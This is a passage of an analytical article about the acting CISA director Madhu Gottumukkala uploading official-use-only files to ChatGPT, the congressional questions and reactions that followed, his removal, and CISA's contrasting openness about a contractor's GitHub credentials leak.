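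CISA may have answered Grassley even though his June letter doesn't mention a reply, because he has left out a reply before. On 3 July 2024, he wrote to CISA about an intrusion into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held information about chemical facilities and the people with access to them. Jen Easterly, then the director, replied on 1 August. In a follow-up in March 2025, Grassley went through her reply in detail and complained that it had left four of his questions unanswered and answered three others only in part. Both of his 2026 letters list the July 2024 letter, but neither mentions that Easterly answered it. He evidently doesn't note replies when he is only listing his past letters, so the June letter would probably look the same whether or not CISA had replied.

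His website isn't a reliable guide either. It carries some replies, such as a letter from CISA (2024) answering his questions about critical infrastructure and ransomware. But Easterly's reply appeared there only as an attachment to the March 2025 follow-up, more than seven months after she sent it. The committee could also have an unpublished reply to the February 2026 letter. More than nine months have passed since the deadline, which makes a full and interesting reply slightly less likely.

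Grassley's continued use of the word "allegations" is slightly more informative, because he would have had less reason to keep using it if CISA had confirmed the uploads in writing. But the background paragraphs of his two 2026 letters are nearly identical, so his staff may have copied the cautious wording from the first letter into the second.

Even if CISA replied, it may not have sent the review. Easterly's 2024 letter was two pages long plus an enclosure, and Grassley was still asking for the forensic results months later.

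### The defence and the critics

McCarthy defended Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT as authorised and limited. Hansen reports that McCarthy also stressed the agency's commitment to AI and cited an executive order by President Trump that encourages federal agencies to use it. Gottumukkala's permission to use ChatGPT is a reasonable answer to the charge that he evaded the agency's block on it, but it does not address the complaint about what he uploaded.

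Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, treated the uploads as further proof that Gottumukkala was the wrong person for the job. "At best, he's in over his head, if not unfit to lead," he said in a statement Hansen quotes. He also pointed to reports that Gottumukkala had failed a polygraph test and blamed Noem for damaging the department's credibility. He did not ask for the review in his published remarks.

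DHS must notify Thompson's committee, among others, in writing when it decides that an event is a "major incident" under federal information security law. It sent such a notice after the 2024 intrusion, and Thompson was a named recipient. His quoted remarks on ChatGPT rely on press reports and don't mention a notice, which is slight evidence that DHS never classed the uploads as a major incident. The evidence is only slight because the 2024 notice was marked For Official Use Only (FOUO), and Thompson might not have discussed a similar one in public.

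J.B. Branch, who works on the accountability of large technology companies at Public Citizen, went further than Thompson. He called the uploads "a fireable offense," compared them to a mistake an intern might make on the first day, and said that senators should hold a public hearing immediately.

Branch has a point that the head of a cybersecurity agency should be held to a higher standard than ordinary staff. But his statement doesn't fit well with the group's unsupported claim, in the same press release, that Gottumukkala had permission to upload the documents. If he did, the people who authorised it would deserve much of the blame, and Branch says that "procurement and governance failures" contributed. Whether the uploads justified dismissal depends on what was in the files and what Gottumukkala had been told, which Grassley asks about in his fourth and fifth questions.

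There is no sign that the Senate held the hearing Branch wanted. Gottumukkala did appear before a House appropriations subcommittee on 11 February, six days after Grassley's letter. His written statement, *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala* (2026), is about the effects of a possible DHS shutdown.

### Why did Gottumukkala leave?

DHS removed Gottumukkala from CISA late on Thursday 26 February 2026 and made him director of strategic implementation at its headquarters. An unnamed DHS official told reporters he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and praised him for tackling bureaucracy and saving money on contracts. According to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), a senior DHS official described the new job as part of Noem's efforts against waste, fraud and abuse. The quoted statements don't mention ChatGPT.

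News outlets did mention it, as background:

- Axios wrote that the move came amid growing concern about whether he was qualified, and listed the uploads and the polygraph.
- Cybersecurity Dive named the uploads among several controversies, along with the polygraph and his campaign to remove CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello.
- SecurityWeek's *Nick Andersen Appointed Acting Director of CISA* said that he left "after reports" of the uploads and the failed polygraph, which gives an order of events and not a cause.

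The closest thing to a reported motive for the reassignment is second-hand. Raw Story's *Noem refused to fire 'asleep at the wheel' ally*, relaying Politico, reported that the move let Noem avoid the political fallout of firing him over widespread complaints that he was unsuited to the role. The uploads may well have contributed to those complaints, but such complaints had many other sources, including the staff cuts he carried out and his lack of experience in cybersecurity leadership.

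The timing of his removal is also weak evidence of what the review concluded. Gottumukkala stayed in charge for about six months after the August 2025 meetings about his handling of FOUO material, and for 30 days after Politico's article. If the uploads played a part in his removal, the publicity looks like a more immediate trigger than anything the reviewers found. That is a guess about Noem's reasons, and it doesn't imply that the review cleared him, since she could have received critical findings and kept him anyway. The official's praise is equally weak evidence, because departments often praise people they are moving out of a job.

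He appears to have left the headquarters post in March, after only a few weeks. No available account explains this second departure or connects it to the uploads. Much of the department's leadership was changing at the time. FedScoop reported that Noem would leave at the end of March and that DHS was replacing its chief information security officer and his deputy.

Costello left CISA at about the same time as Gottumukkala. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Gottumukkala finally succeeded in removing him on 26 February, hours before Gottumukkala was himself removed, while FedScoop says that Costello resigned. Within about five weeks of the end of February, the person who uploaded the files, the CISA official whose office handled his exception and the secretary they both served under had all left their posts. Anyone now trying to find out what the review concluded would have to rely more on whatever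 the reviewers wrote down.

Andersen was still acting director in early November. In *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, Starks (2026) quotes Thompson crediting Andersen with restoring stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership". Thompson did not name Gottumukkala or mention ChatGPT in that remark.

### How CISA handled the GitHub leak

CISA has been much more open about another exposure. In May 2026, it learned that an employee of a CISA contractor had put the agency's internal passwords and access keys in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing website. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the security news site that alerted the agency, reported that the repository held 844 megabytes of data, including administrative credentials for three government cloud servers, and had been public for almost six months.

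Within days, CISA spokesman Marco DiSandro said there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised as a result of this incident", but that the agency was still investigating. KrebsOnSecurity noted in May that CISA had not yet responded to questions about how long the data had been exposed.

On 9 July, about eight weeks after the alert, CISA published a review of its own response. MeriTalk's *CISA Details Lessons Learned From GitHub Credentials Leak* reports that investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the credentials outside CISA's environments, or that the leak had compromised mission systems or customer data. CISA also acknowledged that it had no response plan for this kind of leak and had to write one while dealing with it. Preston Werntz, the acting chief information officer, co-wrote the review. His office had handled Gottumukkala's request for ChatGPT the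 year before.

In the sixteen months since the reported alerts, CISA has published nothing comparable about the ChatGPT files. It hasn't even said that it has no indication of harm.

There are fairly ordinary explanations for this contrast. Outside researchers had found the GitHub repository and could describe its contents, so CISA gained little by staying quiet, but no outsider is known to have seen the ChatGPT files. CISA could also publish the GitHub inquiry on its own authority, whereas senior DHS officials led the ChatGPT review, which concerned the conduct of a named political appointee. By May the agency also had a new acting director, Andersen, who may have been more willing to publish.

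CISA could replace the leaked passwords and search its own logs for anyone using them, but it couldn't replace a contracting document or use those logs to trace the file after it reached OpenAI.

The 2024 intrusion shows that a statement of "no indication" is only as reliable as the agency's view of what happened. Easterly told Grassley that CISA had "not seen any indications" of anyone improperly accessing or removing records. The DHS notice enclosed with her letter said that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because it had limited visibility into an old system. That system held personal information on 506,191 people, and DHS rated the risk to them as moderate. The two statements were compatible, but the first alone was more reassuring. If CISA ever says that it has no indication of harm from the ChatGPT uploads, it will matter whether the agency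 asked OpenAI.
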